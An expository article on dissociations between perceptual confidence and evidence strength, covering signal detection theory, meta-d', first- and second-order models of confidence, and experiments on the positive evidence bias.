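# Dissociations between perceptual confidence and evidence strength, and their use on neural networks

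## What it means for confidence and evidence to come apart, and how it is measured

Perceptual confidence is how sure someone is that a judgement about something seen, heard or felt is correct. Psychologists have collected ratings of it since the nineteenth century. In 1884 Charles Sanders Peirce and Joseph Jastrow tested themselves with pairs of slightly different pressures on a finger. They judged which pressure was stronger and rated their confidence from 0, meaning no preference for either answer, to 3. Even when they gave a rating of 0, they were correct well over half the time, as Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues recount in *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* (2024).

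Confidence and accuracy usually rise and fall together. When a picture has higher contrast, people answer more accurately and more confidently, and adding noise lowers both. Nearly any theory of confidence fits such data, which makes it hard to find out where confidence comes from. Researchers therefore look for confidence-accuracy dissociations, in which one condition gives higher confidence than another with equal or lower accuracy. *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells apples from oranges and apples from peaches equally well in noisy images, but is consistently more confident about one of the two. Perhaps the earliest real case comes from memory research. In 1981, Endel Tulving showed people a series of pictures and later asked them to pick the old picture out of a pair. They chose more accurately but less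 confidently when the new picture closely resembled the old one in the pair than when it resembled a different picture from the series.

In perception alone, well over fifty studies in the last fifteen years have reported dissociations between confidence and evidence strength. Neuroscientists use them to argue that the brain computes confidence from its own internal signals rather than from stimulus strength. Researchers have since run some of the same designs on artificial neural networks, whose internal signals they can read directly. They ask whether a network's confidence depends at all on its own state, or only on the image it receives.

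### One trial

A faint grating, a patch of blurry stripes tilted left or right, flashes on a screen. The observer presses a key to report the tilt, then rates how sure she is from 1 to 4.

The experimenter controls the stimulus strength, such as the contrast of the stripes, and can repeat it exactly. The grating produces internal evidence, the noisy signal on which the observer bases her decision. This signal varies from trial to trial even when the grating does not, because the stimulus adds to sensory activity that is already fluctuating. Confidence is the rating she gives, and accuracy is how often her key presses match the actual tilts, which is only useful when measured over many trials.

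In everyday speech, "evidence" means both a stimulus, such as a grating, and the internal signal it produces, which causes much confusion. A confidence rating can diverge from the strength of the stimulus while tracking the internal signal perfectly. Researchers can't observe this signal in a human, so they have to infer it with a model.

### Signal detection theory

The standard model is signal detection theory. It boils the internal evidence on each trial down to one number, x, on a line that runs from left-looking (negative) to right-looking (positive). Suppose left-tilted gratings give values of x that scatter in a bell curve around −0.5, and right-tilted gratings give the same curve around +0.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The measure d' (d-prime) expresses how well the observer can tell the two tilts apart, as the distance between the two means in units of the standard deviation:

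d' = (0.5 − (−0.5)) / 1 = 1

The observer decides which key to press by comparing x with a criterion, a threshold on internal evidence. The best criterion here is 0, where the curves cross, so she answers "right" when x is above 0 and "left" when it is below. A right-tilted grating produces a value above 0 on about 69% of trials, and a left-tilted one produces a value below 0 equally often, so she is correct about 69% of the time. On the other 31% of trials, noise moves x to the wrong side of 0. She can't tell which trials these are from x alone, because either grating can produce the same value, such as 0.3.

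Confidence ratings need further criteria on the same line. Suppose the observer reports high confidence when x is below −1 or above +1. A value of exactly +1 is about 2.7 times as likely to come from a right-tilted grating as from a left-tilted one, so "right" has a 73% chance of being correct. She gives high confidence on 38% of trials and is right on 82% of them, compared with 61% of the low-confidence trials. Much of the early modelling treated distance from the choice criterion as confidence, according to *Consensus Goals in the Field of Visual Metacognition* (Rahnev, Balsdon and colleagues, 2022), a joint statement by 26 researchers.

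Criteria are partly up to the observer, and a shift in one can easily pass for a change in sensitivity. Suppose she becomes reluctant to answer "right" and moves her choice criterion from 0 to 1. Her accuracy drops from 69% to 62%, and a researcher who looked only at percent correct would conclude that she sees the gratings less well. She does not. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, give the formulas that undo the confusion:

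d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here the hit rate is the share of right-tilted gratings she answers with "right", the false-alarm rate is the share of left-tilted gratings she answers with "right", c is the choice criterion, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations. Her hit rate is now 31% and her false-alarm rate is 7%, so her d' is still −0.5 + 1.5 = 1.

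The same thing happens with confidence, where it matters more for dissociations. If the two confidence criteria move inwards from ±1 to ±0.5, the observer reports high confidence on 66% of trials instead of 38%, but her accuracy is still 69% and her internal evidence has not changed. By the definition above, this is a confidence-accuracy dissociation, even though she has only used the upper end of the scale more generously. In *Confidence in consciousness research*, the philosopher Matthias Michel imagines experimenters who pay him $100 for every "guess" answer. He says he would answer "guess" every time, but the money would not affect his perceptual system.

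One way to tell a moved criterion from a changed percept is to add a task that depends less on the choice. *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience* describes experiments in which observers compared the length of a line with a reference under three kinds of bias: the Müller-Lyer illusion (in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter), a change in base rates (how often each answer was correct), and a change in payoffs. All three strongly biased the observers' responses. When observers instead reproduced the line's length, the illusion changed what they drew, while there was weak evidence that the change in base rates had no effect.

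Overconfidence alone, though well documented by psychologists, reveals little about mechanism. As Rahnev points out, someone who is right 70% of the time and reports 85% confidence may simply like high numbers. A dissociation compares two conditions in the same person, on the same scale and preferably in shuffled order, so a general liking for high numbers would raise confidence in both. The observer may still use different criteria in the two conditions, or use the same criteria when she should use different ones.

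### Ways of collecting confidence

Ratings are the most common method of measuring confidence and the easiest to run. The step from 1 to 2 on a rating scale may not reflect the same rise in confidence as the step from 3 to 4, so, as Michel notes, an average rating is strictly speaking meaningless. Researchers routinely average ratings anyway, usually without serious problems. People also sometimes press the wrong key, or press "guess" because they have just pressed "confident" several times in a row.

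In wagering designs, the observer bets on her decision instead of rating her confidence on a scale. The bet gives her a reason to take the question seriously, but a cautious gambler will bet low even when she is fairly sure, so the size of the bet still depends on her criterion. In opt-out designs, the observer may decline to decide, typically for a small certain reward, and the share of trials she declines measures her lack of confidence. Opt-out designs need no verbal instructions, and researchers have used them with monkeys.

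Confidence can also be measured by comparison instead of ratings. In the confidence forced-choice task, the observer makes two perceptual decisions in a row and then picks the one that seems more likely to be correct. In a close variant, the observer reports which of two intervals contained the more visible stimulus. *Confidence in incomplete visual search* names two advantages over ratings: the observer does not have to map an inner feeling onto an arbitrary scale, and the experimenter gets a direct comparison between two stimuli. If two conditions are equal in accuracy and people still pick one more than half the time, confidence favours that condition. *Long-term perceptual priors drive confidence bias that favors prior-congruent evidence* describes a design of this kind. It compared motion displays in which the visual system's built-in expectation of slow movement helped determine the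 perceived direction with displays in which that expectation was uninformative. The experiment matched how people decided in the two conditions and then tested whether confidence still favoured one. The method yields only relative confidence, and a habit of favouring the most recent interval would distort it, so the order has to vary.

### Average confidence and meta-d'

Average confidence measures how readily an observer gives high ratings, but it doesn't show whether she gives them on the trials she gets right. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) illustrates the difference with a hypothetical case. A person answers general-knowledge questions and gets 60% right. She rates every correct answer as 90% likely to be correct and every wrong one as 80% likely. Her average confidence is 86%, far above her 60% accuracy, yet a cutoff at 85% would perfectly separate her right answers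 from her wrong ones.

Fleming and Lau warn against measuring this sorting by correlating confidence with accuracy across trials, because the correlation depends on how freely a person gives high ratings. In the worked example, the correlation is 0.22 with confidence criteria at ±1. Moving the criteria to ±2, so that the same observer gives high ratings less often for the same evidence, lowers it to 0.14.

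Maniscalco and Lau developed meta-d' to get round this. It measures how well confidence separates correct from wrong answers, on the same scale as d'. Imagine an ideal observer who rates her confidence from exactly the x that produced her choice. For any d', signal detection theory then fixes how her high ratings divide between right and wrong answers. Among her correct "right" answers, the share with high confidence is

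[1 − Φ(c₂ − d'/2)] / [1 − Φ(c − d'/2)]

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, c the choice criterion and c₂ the confidence criterion. For her wrong "right" answers, −d'/2 becomes +d'/2. In the worked example this gives high confidence on 45% of correct answers and 22% of errors. To find meta-d', a researcher runs the calculation backwards: she takes a real person's shares and searches for the d' at which the ideal observer would have produced them. If the person rates as well as the ideal observer, meta-d' equals d'. If she loses information on the way to the rating, it is lower. Maniscalco and Lau simulated ten million trials with a d' of 2 and added noise, with a standard deviation of 1, to the evidence used for confidence only. The choices were unaffected, and meta-d' came out at 1.07.

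They fit the answers "left" and "right" separately because pooling them can make an observer with uneven confidence criteria look worse at knowing when she is right, even though her evidence is identical. For example, at a d' of 2, an observer with confidence criteria at −1 and +1 has high confidence on 59% of correct answers and 14% of errors, pooled over both answers. With criteria at −1.5 and +0.76, she has high confidence on 54% of correct answers and 14% of errors.

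A difference in average confidence between conditions can reflect the criteria, or the size or spread of the internal evidence. A difference in meta-d' reflects how much information about correctness reaches the ratings. Either can change without the other. For example, extra noise at the rating stage lowers meta-d' but largely averages out over trials, so it does not reliably produce a difference in average confidence between conditions. Most dissociations in the literature are differences in average confidence. The inventors of meta-d' call it "descriptive but not explanatory", because it cannot identify a cause when noisy evidence and criteria that vary across trials both reduce it.

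Nuisance factors also affect meta-d'. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on large existing data sets. Meta-d' rose steeply as the task got easier, with an average effect size of 2.47 standard deviations between the hardest and easiest conditions. Dividing it by d', which gives a ratio that researchers call metacognitive efficiency, changed the effect size to −0.18. Both measures still rose somewhat when he recoded the ratings towards higher confidence (effect sizes of 0.44 and 0.27). Both also needed at least 100 trials per person to give a usable figure. With 50, estimates from odd and even trials barely agreed.

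### Matching accuracy, and how a match can mislead

A dissociation between confidence and evidence strength is only as convincing as the match in performance between conditions. Researchers usually measure performance at several stimulus strengths in each condition, then choose strengths that give equal d'. Matching percent correct works less well because it also depends on the choice criterion. Researchers can't match single trials on d' because it is calculated from a set of trials.

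Many laboratories use a staircase to set task difficulty. In the common version, the computer makes the task harder after two correct answers in a row and easier after each wrong one. The difficulty settles where two correct answers in a row are as likely as not, which means an accuracy of √0.5, or about 71%. The staircase produces the planned average accuracy, but it keeps changing the stimulus and so mixes easy trials with hard ones. Rahnev and Fleming (2019), in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, illustrate the problem with an extreme mixture in which half the trials have no visible stimulus and give 50% correct, and half have an obvious one and give 100%. Overall accuracy is 75%, the same as for a uniformly middling stimulus, but rating confidence becomes trivial because subjects need only report low confidence when they see nothing and high confidence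 when they see the stimulus.

They then showed that real staircases produce a milder version of this. Using earlier data from 31 people who had judged the contrast of patches, they compared the trials at each person's most frequent contrast with the full set of trials. The two sets did not differ reliably in d', but meta-d' was 0.24 higher in the full set, and the ratio of meta-d' to d' was 0.18 higher. This inflation matters because an observer who bases her confidence only on the contrast, with no access to her own noise, would still have a positive meta-d' on mixed trials.

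Noise can also make performance look matched when it isn't. With 100 trials and a true accuracy around 70%, a measured score is typically off by four or five percentage points. If true accuracy is 75% in one condition and 69% in the other, roughly one participant in five will still score no better in the easier condition. A researcher who keeps only the participants whose scores look equal is selecting for chance error, and the difference would reappear in a second session. Jimenez and colleagues describe this regression to the mean in studies of unconscious perception, where researchers kept only the participants who had scored at chance on an awareness test. They also warn against treating a non-significant difference as proof that there is no difference. To show convincingly that performance is matched, a researcher needs many trials and an estimate of how large a difference in d' is still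 consistent with the data.

Matching accuracy near the top of the scale also fails, because accuracy there barely rises as the evidence gets stronger. An unbiased observer is right 99.4% of the time at a d' of 5 and 99.98% of the time at a d' of 7, so in a session of 100 trials both conditions look perfect. But if her confidence criterion is 3 units from the centre, she reports high confidence on 31% of trials in the harder condition and 69% in the easier one. This would look like a large dissociation between confidence and evidence, even though the evidence also differed. Conversely, if ratings have reached the top of their scale in both conditions, they hide a real difference in confidence.

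### Three claims about confidence

If a dissociation survives these checks, what it shows depends on which of three claims one wants to support, and these differ considerably in strength.

Claim 1 is that confidence depends on the observer's internal state and not on the stimulus alone. People's confidence ratings help separate their right answers from their wrong ones, which would be impossible if ratings of the same grating differed only at random. In one data set from Rahnev's assessment of measures, 70 people each completed 3,000 trials at a single level of difficulty, and their meta-d' averaged 1.14. Experiments that change what people perceive while the stimulus stays the same provide more direct support. *Perceptual confidence judgments reflect self-consistency* describes experiments in which observers looked at an adapting pattern for half a second, which biased how they then saw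 the orientation or colour of a brief test stimulus. They judged one orientation and one colour and picked the judgement they were more confident about. Their confidence followed what they reported seeing, including the biases, rather than what was on the screen.

Claim 2 is that confidence uses the internal evidence by a different rule from the one that makes the choice. For example, the choice might compare the evidence for "left" with the evidence for "right", while confidence depends only on the evidence for the winner. Claim 3 is that a separate process represents the first decision or its evidence and estimates how reliable it is. This is closest to what people ordinarily mean by knowing how well one has done. Claim 1 follows from either claim 2 or claim 3 but implies neither of them. Claim 2 doesn't imply claim 3, because a fixed formula can weight the evidence differently from the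 choice rule without representing any decision.

A simple device can satisfy claim 1 without satisfying claims 2 or 3. Suppose a box has two light sensors, one behind a left-tilted set of slits and one behind a right-tilted set. A circuit subtracts one sensor's voltage from the other's and amplifies the result. The box prints "right" if the result is positive and "left" if it is negative, along with the size of the result as its confidence. Because the circuit is noisy, the same grating gives a different number each time, so the box's confidence depends on its internal state and claim 1 holds. Claim 2 fails because choice and confidence come from the same subtraction, measured against the same zero point. Claim 3 fails because nothing in the box represents that it has made a decision or how often its decisions are right. The box would still pass several tests that sound impressive. Its confidence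 would tend to be higher when its answers were correct, its meta-d' would equal its d', and if someone turned up the amplifier, so that signal and noise grew together, it would print higher confidence at the same accuracy. A confidence-accuracy dissociation can therefore occur when only claim 1 holds.

### First-order and second-order models

The best-known formal version of this contrast comes from Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*. The box is an example of what they call a first-order model, in which the same internal sample produces both the choice and the confidence. Their second-order model has two samples, one for the choice and one for confidence, and a correlation, ρ, expresses how much of their noise is shared. The observer uses her confidence sample and the answer she gave to infer how likely that answer is to be correct. Fleming and Daw compare this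 to judging someone else's performance. A bystander who had glimpsed the grating herself and seen which key the other person pressed would make the same inference. They place a postdecisional model between these two, in which evidence keeps arriving after the choice and adds to the original sample.

| Finding | First-order | Postdecisional | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence rises with stimulus strength after correct answers and falls after errors | yes | yes | yes |
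| The observer can judge her own answer to be probably wrong | no | yes | yes |
| Making the choice changes the confidence that follows | no | no | yes |

The first-order model produces the pattern in the top row, falling confidence after errors, without any self-monitoring, though the pattern looks much like it. When d' rises from 1 to 3 in the bell-curve example, the average distance of x from the criterion grows from 1.0 to 1.6 on correct trials and shrinks from 0.64 to 0.44 on errors. It shrinks on errors because, with a strong stimulus, only unusually large noise moves x to the wrong side, and it seldom moves x far past the criterion. The box would show the same pattern.

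Error detection does distinguish the models. In a first-order model, confidence in a two-way choice cannot fall below 50%, because the observer would have given the other answer if the sample had favoured it. Confidence can fall below 50% if it draws on a second sample. Suppose the two samples share no noise and follow the bell curves above. The observer presses "left", and her confidence sample is +1.5. Based on that sample alone, "left" has an 18% chance of being correct. Her presses are right 69% of the time, so knowing that she pressed "left" raises the chance to 33%, and she concludes that she probably made a mistake. People do catch their own errors in simple laboratory tasks, often very quickly. The postdecisional model also allows for this, so error detection is evidence against the plain first-order model but does not establish claim 3.

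The step from 18% to 33% leads to the only prediction in the table that is unique to the second-order model. If people's own answers serve as evidence, confidence ratings given after a choice should separate right from wrong answers better than ratings given before it, and should be lower on average. Fleming and Daw tested this on published data from people who rated their confidence that a word solved an anagram, either before or after deciding. Those who decided first did separate right from wrong better, and their confidence was lower, but not by a statistically significant amount. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* later reported two experiments in which people sometimes had information about their own action. Metacognitive efficiency rose with that information in both experiments, but overall confidence fell in only one. These results support the prediction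 of better separation more strongly than the prediction of lower average confidence.

The models also differ on meta-d'. If confidence draws on the same sample as the choice, or a noisier copy, true meta-d' cannot exceed d'. Maniscalco and Lau had suggested that higher values were artefacts of estimation or of unstable criteria. Fleming and Daw reply that such values turn up routinely and are expected if the confidence sample carries information that was not available for the choice. Raising the correlation ρ between the two samples, while holding the quality of the confidence sample constant, makes the model worse at detecting its errors because the samples tend to be wrong together. When ρ reaches 1 and both samples are equally noisy, the model reduces to a first-order one.

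That flexibility makes the second-order model hard to refute, because data that fit a first-order model also fit a second-order model with ρ near 1. The effect of choosing also has rival explanations. A rating that follows a choice usually comes later, which leaves more time for evidence to build up. In a study of moving dots by Kvam and colleagues, people who had to choose gave less extreme and more accurate confidence judgements than people who only clicked a mouse, and the researchers modelled the choice as interfering with incoming evidence. Forgetting could also explain the effect. If the evidence has partly faded by the time of the rating, the observer has good reason to rely on her memory of which key she pressed, and Fleming and Daw accept that a single fading stream of evidence would then be enough. Her confidence would take account of her decision, as claim 3 requires, without a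 parallel channel.

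## Raising the evidence for both answers while accuracy stays the same

When the total evidence in a display goes up, people become more confident about which side has more, even if they are no more accurate. Mazor, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2023) use an example to show why this is odd in *Paradoxical evidence weighting in confidence judgments for detection and discrimination*. Someone deciding whether there are more ants in the kitchen or in the living room compares the two counts, so the total number of ants in the house should not affect the answer or their confidence in it.

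The single line of signal detection theory can't show the total, because x is already a difference. It takes two numbers: the evidence for "right", R, and the evidence for "left", L. Suppose a right-tilted grating raises R by 1 on average, a left-tilted one raises L by 1, and each number carries its own noise with variance σ². If the two tilts are equally common, the bell curves give

log odds that "right" is correct = (R − L) / σ²

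The chance of being correct does not depend on the total, R + L. With σ² = 1, an observer who answers "right" has a 73% chance of being correct whether R = 1.5 and L = 0.5 or R = 3.5 and L = 2.5. *Confidence is detection-like in high-dimensional spaces* (2024) makes the same point about any choice between two symmetrical hypotheses.

Under the balance-of-evidence rule, confidence is the evidence for the chosen answer minus the evidence for the other answer, so it is 1 in both cases. Under the positive-evidence rule, confidence is the evidence for the chosen answer alone, so it is 1.5 in one case and 3.5 in the other, even though the chance of being right is the same.

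An overall-strength manipulation changes the stimulus to raise signal and noise together, or to raise the evidence for both answers, so that accuracy can stay the same. If confidence still rises, that seems to support claim 2, that confidence and the choice use the internal evidence by different rules. The support is weaker if internal noise grows along with the evidence. The typical difference between R and L then grows too, so a single rule is enough to raise confidence, as in the box with two light sensors.

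### Building and matching the stimuli

One way to raise the total evidence is to strengthen two competing stimuli at once. Koizumi, Maniscalco and Lau (2015) laid a left-tilted grating over a right-tilted one and asked people which had the higher contrast. Both gratings had high contrast in one condition and low contrast in the other. According to Rahnev, people were equally accurate in the two conditions but more confident in the high-contrast one. Odegaard and colleagues (2018) got the same result with dots that drifted left and right at the same time, and several other groups have replicated it.

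The alternative is to raise signal and noise together. Samaha and Denison (2022), in *The positive evidence bias in perceptual confidence is unlikely post-decisional*, mixed a tilted grating with random black-and-white speckle. The strong version had a higher-contrast grating in full-contrast speckle, and the weak version had a lower-contrast grating in half-contrast speckle.

It is tempting to match the conditions by adding the same amount to both sides, since this leaves the physical difference alone. In one of their experiments Mazor and colleagues did so with two flickering patches, one of which was on average 5 brightness steps (out of 255) brighter than the other. On half the trials they brightened both patches by 2 steps. For a change that small the method is reasonable. For larger ones it fails, because sensory noise grows with the strength of the stimulus, and a fixed difference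 is harder to see between two bright patches than between two dim ones. According to Weber's law, the smallest difference people can detect grows in proportion to the overall strength. If the difference Δ and the noise σ both grow by a factor k, then

d' = kΔ / kσ = Δ / σ

and accuracy stays put. Samaha had relied on this in earlier experiments, finding one grating contrast that gave about 75% correct in full-contrast speckle and then halving everything.

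For the 2022 experiment, Samaha and Denison checked the match in each person instead. Before the main task, they used two interleaved staircases, with 200 trials in total, to find the grating contrast that gave about 75% correct in each kind of speckle. With a brief stimulus, these contrasts averaged 4.35% in the strong speckle and 2.33% in the weak, close to the two-to-one ratio that Weber's law predicts. The researchers dropped three of their 26 participants because their ratios were far from this. They held the contrasts fixed during the main task to avoid mixing easy trials with hard ones.

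### Two meanings of "positive evidence"

Samaha and Denison call their conditions "high positive evidence" and "low positive evidence", although both the grating and the speckle were stronger in the high condition. The label comes from the hypothesis that made the manipulation popular, which is that confidence ignores the evidence against the chosen answer. If so, raising the evidence for both answers should raise confidence whichever answer a person gives. Researchers came to use the same phrase for the change to the stimulus and for the mental computation, and Rahnev complains that readers sometimes cannot tell which an article means.

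Using "positive evidence" for both the stimulus manipulation and the computation is misleading, because it makes a successful experiment sound like proof of the computation. Rahnev points out that "negative evidence manipulation" would describe the stimulus just as well, since the evidence against the chosen answer also increases. He proposes calling the stimulus change an "overall-strength manipulation" and keeping "positive evidence" for the computation.

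The positive evidence bias is the finding that evidence for the chosen answer moves confidence more than evidence against it. The positive-evidence rule is only one computation that would produce this finding, and an extreme one. Some authors define positive evidence as evidence for the correct answer rather than the chosen one. The two definitions pick out different evidence on every error, and an observer can use only the one based on her choice, because she doesn't know which answer is correct.

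### How large the effect is, and when it arises

In Samaha and Denison's main task, 23 people reported the tilt of the grating and whether their confidence was high or low. They were correct on 78% of strong trials and 79% of weak ones. They reported high confidence on 56% of strong trials and 53% of weak ones, a small difference (p = 0.034). When Mazor and colleagues brightened both patches, the confidence of 100 online participants rose by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a further experiment, confidence also rose by 0.02 when they shifted the colour of both patches.

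Samaha and Denison tested whether the bias arises only after the decision. In most earlier experiments, the stimulus disappeared quickly and people rated their confidence after choosing. Before they gave the rating, evidence might have kept accumulating, as in the postdecisional model, or memory might have distorted it. Samaha and Denison therefore had people report the grating's tilt and their confidence with a single key press. In half the blocks the grating appeared for 50 milliseconds, and in the other half it stayed on the screen until the key press, which came after about a second on average. The bias did not differ reliably between the two conditions (p = 0.53), and metacognitive efficiency did not change with stimulus strength.

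Fading memory is a poor explanation, because confidence was higher for strong stimuli even while the stimulus was in view. The comparison between the two durations provides only limited evidence, because an experiment that barely detects a three-point effect has little power to detect a change in it. A single key press also doesn't guarantee a single decision, since someone can privately settle on "left", keep looking, and then press. Samaha and Denison concede this, but they note that late evidence could explain the bias only if it favoured the chosen answer more for strong stimuli than for weak ones, without making people revise their answers more often in either condition. An earlier experiment found the same bias when people waited up to 12 seconds before responding, which gave them plenty of time to change their minds.

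In the same data, stimulus duration changed confidence four times as much as overall strength did, although the researchers were not looking for this effect. People reported high confidence on 61% of trials when the grating was brief and 49% when it stayed on, but their accuracy did not differ reliably.

Nobody measured what the manipulation did to the internal evidence in these experiments. Zylberberg, Fetsch and Shadlen measured this for moving dots in *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence* (2016). In a standard display, the coherence, roughly the share of dots that move together, is constant during a trial. They varied it randomly from one video frame to the next while keeping its average the same. In one example, the average was 12.8% and the standard deviation was 25.6 percentage points, so the dots drifted the wrong way on about 31% of frames.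 A volatile display therefore contains more momentary motion towards each answer but is no more informative overall.

The team recorded from 26 single neurons and 21 multi-neuron sites in two motion-sensitive areas of the monkey brain. Volatility clearly increased the variance of the responses when motion was weak. It also raised the average response slightly, but this rise cancels out when one subtracts the activity of neurons that prefer one direction from that of neurons that prefer the other. In a task where one monkey and three people answered whenever they were ready, all four answered faster when the motion was volatile. No individual's accuracy fell reliably, but the researchers found a small loss when they pooled these data with those from their confidence experiments. Volatility also made humans and monkeys more confident over the range of stimuli where it hardly reduced accuracy.

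The researchers had predicted this from a model in which an observer adds up evidence until the total reaches a bound. A noisier total moves away from its starting point faster, so it gets close to the bound early. Because this normally happens only when the motion is strong, the observer is confident. The model produces this confidence without any rise in the average signal or any preference for evidence on the chosen side.

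### Weighing evidence for the choice and against it

Zylberberg, Barttfeld and Sigman (2012), in *The construction of confidence in a perceptual decision*, looked for the unequal weighting more directly, using the random fluctuations in any noisy display. Nineteen people watched dots for 0.7 seconds, moved their eyes to a target to report whether the dots drifted up or down, and marked their confidence on a continuous scale. Each did 1,200 trials, at a difficulty that kept them about 67% correct. Afterwards the researchers passed every display through filters that measure how much upward and downward motion it contained from moment to moment. They could then examine how the motion differed on trials when a person chose "up" or was confident.

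When people chose a direction, the display had contained more motion than usual in that direction and less than usual in the opposite one, by about the same amount. Trials with high confidence had more motion in the chosen direction than trials with low confidence, but motion in the opposite direction had little effect on confidence. The researchers concluded that confidence is "virtually blind" to evidence for the rejected answer. Fluctuations in motion affected the choice for about 0.7 seconds but stopped affecting confidence after about a quarter of a second. This early cutoff is hard to reconcile with the idea that confidence relies on evidence arriving after the choice.

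The statistical evidence for the asymmetry is weak. The key test on the dots gives t = 1.84 with 18 degrees of freedom, which is significant at the usual 5% level only in a one-sided test. The researchers also point out a flaw in the dot task, which is that upward and downward motion are not independent because the number of dots is fixed. They therefore ran a second task, in which people judged which of two patches was brighter and the brightness of each patch varied independently every 40 milliseconds. The asymmetry appeared again, but in only five people.

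This analysis is closely related to an overall-strength manipulation. Write C for the evidence for the chosen answer and U for the evidence for the unchosen one, and suppose confidence weights them by a and b:

aC − bU = ½(a + b)(C − U) + ½(a − b)(C + U)

If a is larger than b, confidence rises with the total, C + U. A positive evidence bias is then the same as an effect of total evidence, at least if changes in the stimulus produce proportional changes in the internal evidence.

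Mazor and colleagues found a problem with the claim that choices weigh both sides equally. Someone who looked only at the right-hand patch would answer "right" when it was bright and "left" when it was dim. On her "right" trials the chosen patch would be brighter than usual, and on her "left" trials the unchosen patch would be dimmer than usual. On average, her data would show equal effects of evidence for and against the choice, although she ignored half the display. This symmetry is guaranteed because evidence only counts as "for" or "against" once there is a choice. Mazor and colleagues therefore defined the two sides by the correct answer instead and tested whether total evidence affected accuracy. In two of their four experiments it did not, and in the other two it had small effects in opposite directions. The contrast between choice and confidence still holds, but the evidence for it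 is somewhat less consistent.

Their replications also suggest that "blind" is too strong a word. In a laboratory experiment with ten people and moving dots, motion against the choice again had no detectable effect on confidence. But in three online experiments with about a hundred people each, evidence against the choice clearly lowered confidence, though less than evidence for the choice raised it. In two of the three, this difference was not significant in the fluctuations alone and showed up only when the researchers raised the evidence on both sides. People seem to underweight the evidence against their choice, whereas under the positive-evidence rule they would discard it.

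In *Heuristic use of perceptual evidence leads to dissociation*, Maniscalco, Peters and Lau (2016) derived a less obvious prediction from the rule: as people get better at a task, their confidence in one of the two answers should become a worse guide to whether that answer is correct. *Tuned inhibition in perceptual decision-making circuits can explain seemingly suboptimal confidence behavior* describes the experiment, in which a grating appeared in one of two noise patches, and people reported which side it was on and rated their confidence.

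In a simple example, only the right-hand grating gets stronger. A grating on the left adds 1 to the evidence for "left", a grating on the right adds either 1 or 2 to the evidence for "right", and the evidence for each side has noise with a standard deviation of 1. The observer picks the side with more evidence. The table gives the average evidence for the side she picked, which is her average confidence under the positive-evidence rule.

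| Strength of right grating | "Left", correct | "Left", wrong | "Right", correct | "Right", wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.29 | 0.92 | 1.29 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 1.32 | 2.11 | 0.92 |

Her accuracy for right-hand gratings rises from 76% to 92%. Her confidence in "right" becomes more informative, because correct answers now come with much more evidence. But she wrongly answers "left" only when exceptionally large noise on the left exceeds the evidence from the strong grating on the right. Her wrong "left" answers therefore come with as much evidence as her correct ones, and her confidence no longer differs between them. Under the balance-of-evidence rule, by contrast, wrong "left" answers become easier to recognise, because their average margin shrinks from 0.83 to 0.64.

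As d' rose, people's meta-d' showed the predicted crossover, rising for one answer and falling for the other. This is better evidence for claim 2 than a rise in average confidence, since an observer who simply gives higher confidence ratings overall would not produce the crossover. The inference still depends on the noise being the same on both sides and at every strength.

All of these experiments infer internal evidence from the stimulus or from behaviour. In *Perceptual confidence neglects decision-incongruent evidence in the brain*, Peters, Thesen and colleagues (2017) tried to measure it from activity in the cortex. Six patients with epilepsy, who had electrodes on the surface of the brain for medical reasons, judged whether degraded pictures showed faces or houses. They used one button press to give both their answer and a confidence rating of high or low, and they were right 81% of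 the time.

The researchers trained a classifier to tell from the electrical activity which kind of picture was on the screen. Some signals indicated a face and others a house, so they could compute face evidence and house evidence separately for each trial. The difference between the two predicted the patient's choice better than either kind alone, but adding the evidence against the choice to the evidence for it did not improve the prediction of confidence (p = 0.53). The interaction between the two results was just significant (p = 0.046).

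Failing to find an improvement is weak evidence that the brain ignores something, especially in six people, and confidence might simply be harder to predict than the choice. To address this, Peters and colleagues estimated how well their recordings could predict confidence if it depended on the same signal as the choice, and the actual predictions fell short of that ceiling (p = 0.035). They also compared simulated observers that followed each rule. The positive-evidence rule predicted confidence better in 72.8% of cases, a modest lead given that 50% would mean a tie. The result for the choice is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a predictor that uses both kinds of evidence has an obvious advantage over one that uses only faces or only houses. The recordings do show that signals against the choice were present in the cortex, so if confidence underweights them, the reason isn't that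 the eye or the early visual system failed to deliver them.

### Failures and reversals

Most manipulations of overall evidence strength raise confidence, but a few lower it. In an experiment by Spence and colleagues (2016), people watched dots drift roughly upwards and judged whether their average direction leaned left or right of vertical. When the researchers widened the range of directions and increased the average lean to compensate, accuracy stayed the same but confidence fell. Boldt and colleagues (2017) asked people whether arrays of coloured patches were more red or more blue overall. When they varied the colours more and made the average colour more clearly red or blue to compensate, confidence again fell while accuracy stayed the same.

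Confidence went up when Herce Castañón and colleagues (2019) raised the variability of orientation, along with the contrast, in an array of gratings. This counts against the idea that people lose confidence when they can see that the items disagree. For the coloured patches, Rahnev mentions another possible explanation, that people give less weight to items far from the average, so the extreme patches might contribute less than the experimenter intended. Later modelling suggests that this is not enough to explain the result. For Spence's dots, he speculates that the high-strength display may produce less internal evidence for each answer, but he wants to see the experiment replicated first. Whatever their explanation, the reversals are a reason for caution about the method, because "overall strength" describes the stimulus, and whether internal evidence increases with it has to be tested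 for each display.

A change of instructions can also reverse the effect. In *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, 32 people saw two clouds of dots and were asked to pick the one with either the most or the fewest. A larger total number of dots raised their confidence when they looked for the most, and lowered it by a greater amount when they looked for the fewest. An observer who gives extra weight to evidence for her choice would behave this way, because every additional dot counts against an answer of "fewest". A general tendency to feel surer about busy or bright displays can't explain the reversal. However, the experiment did not equate accuracy, and a fixed difference is harder to see among more dots, which may be why confidence fell more than it rose.

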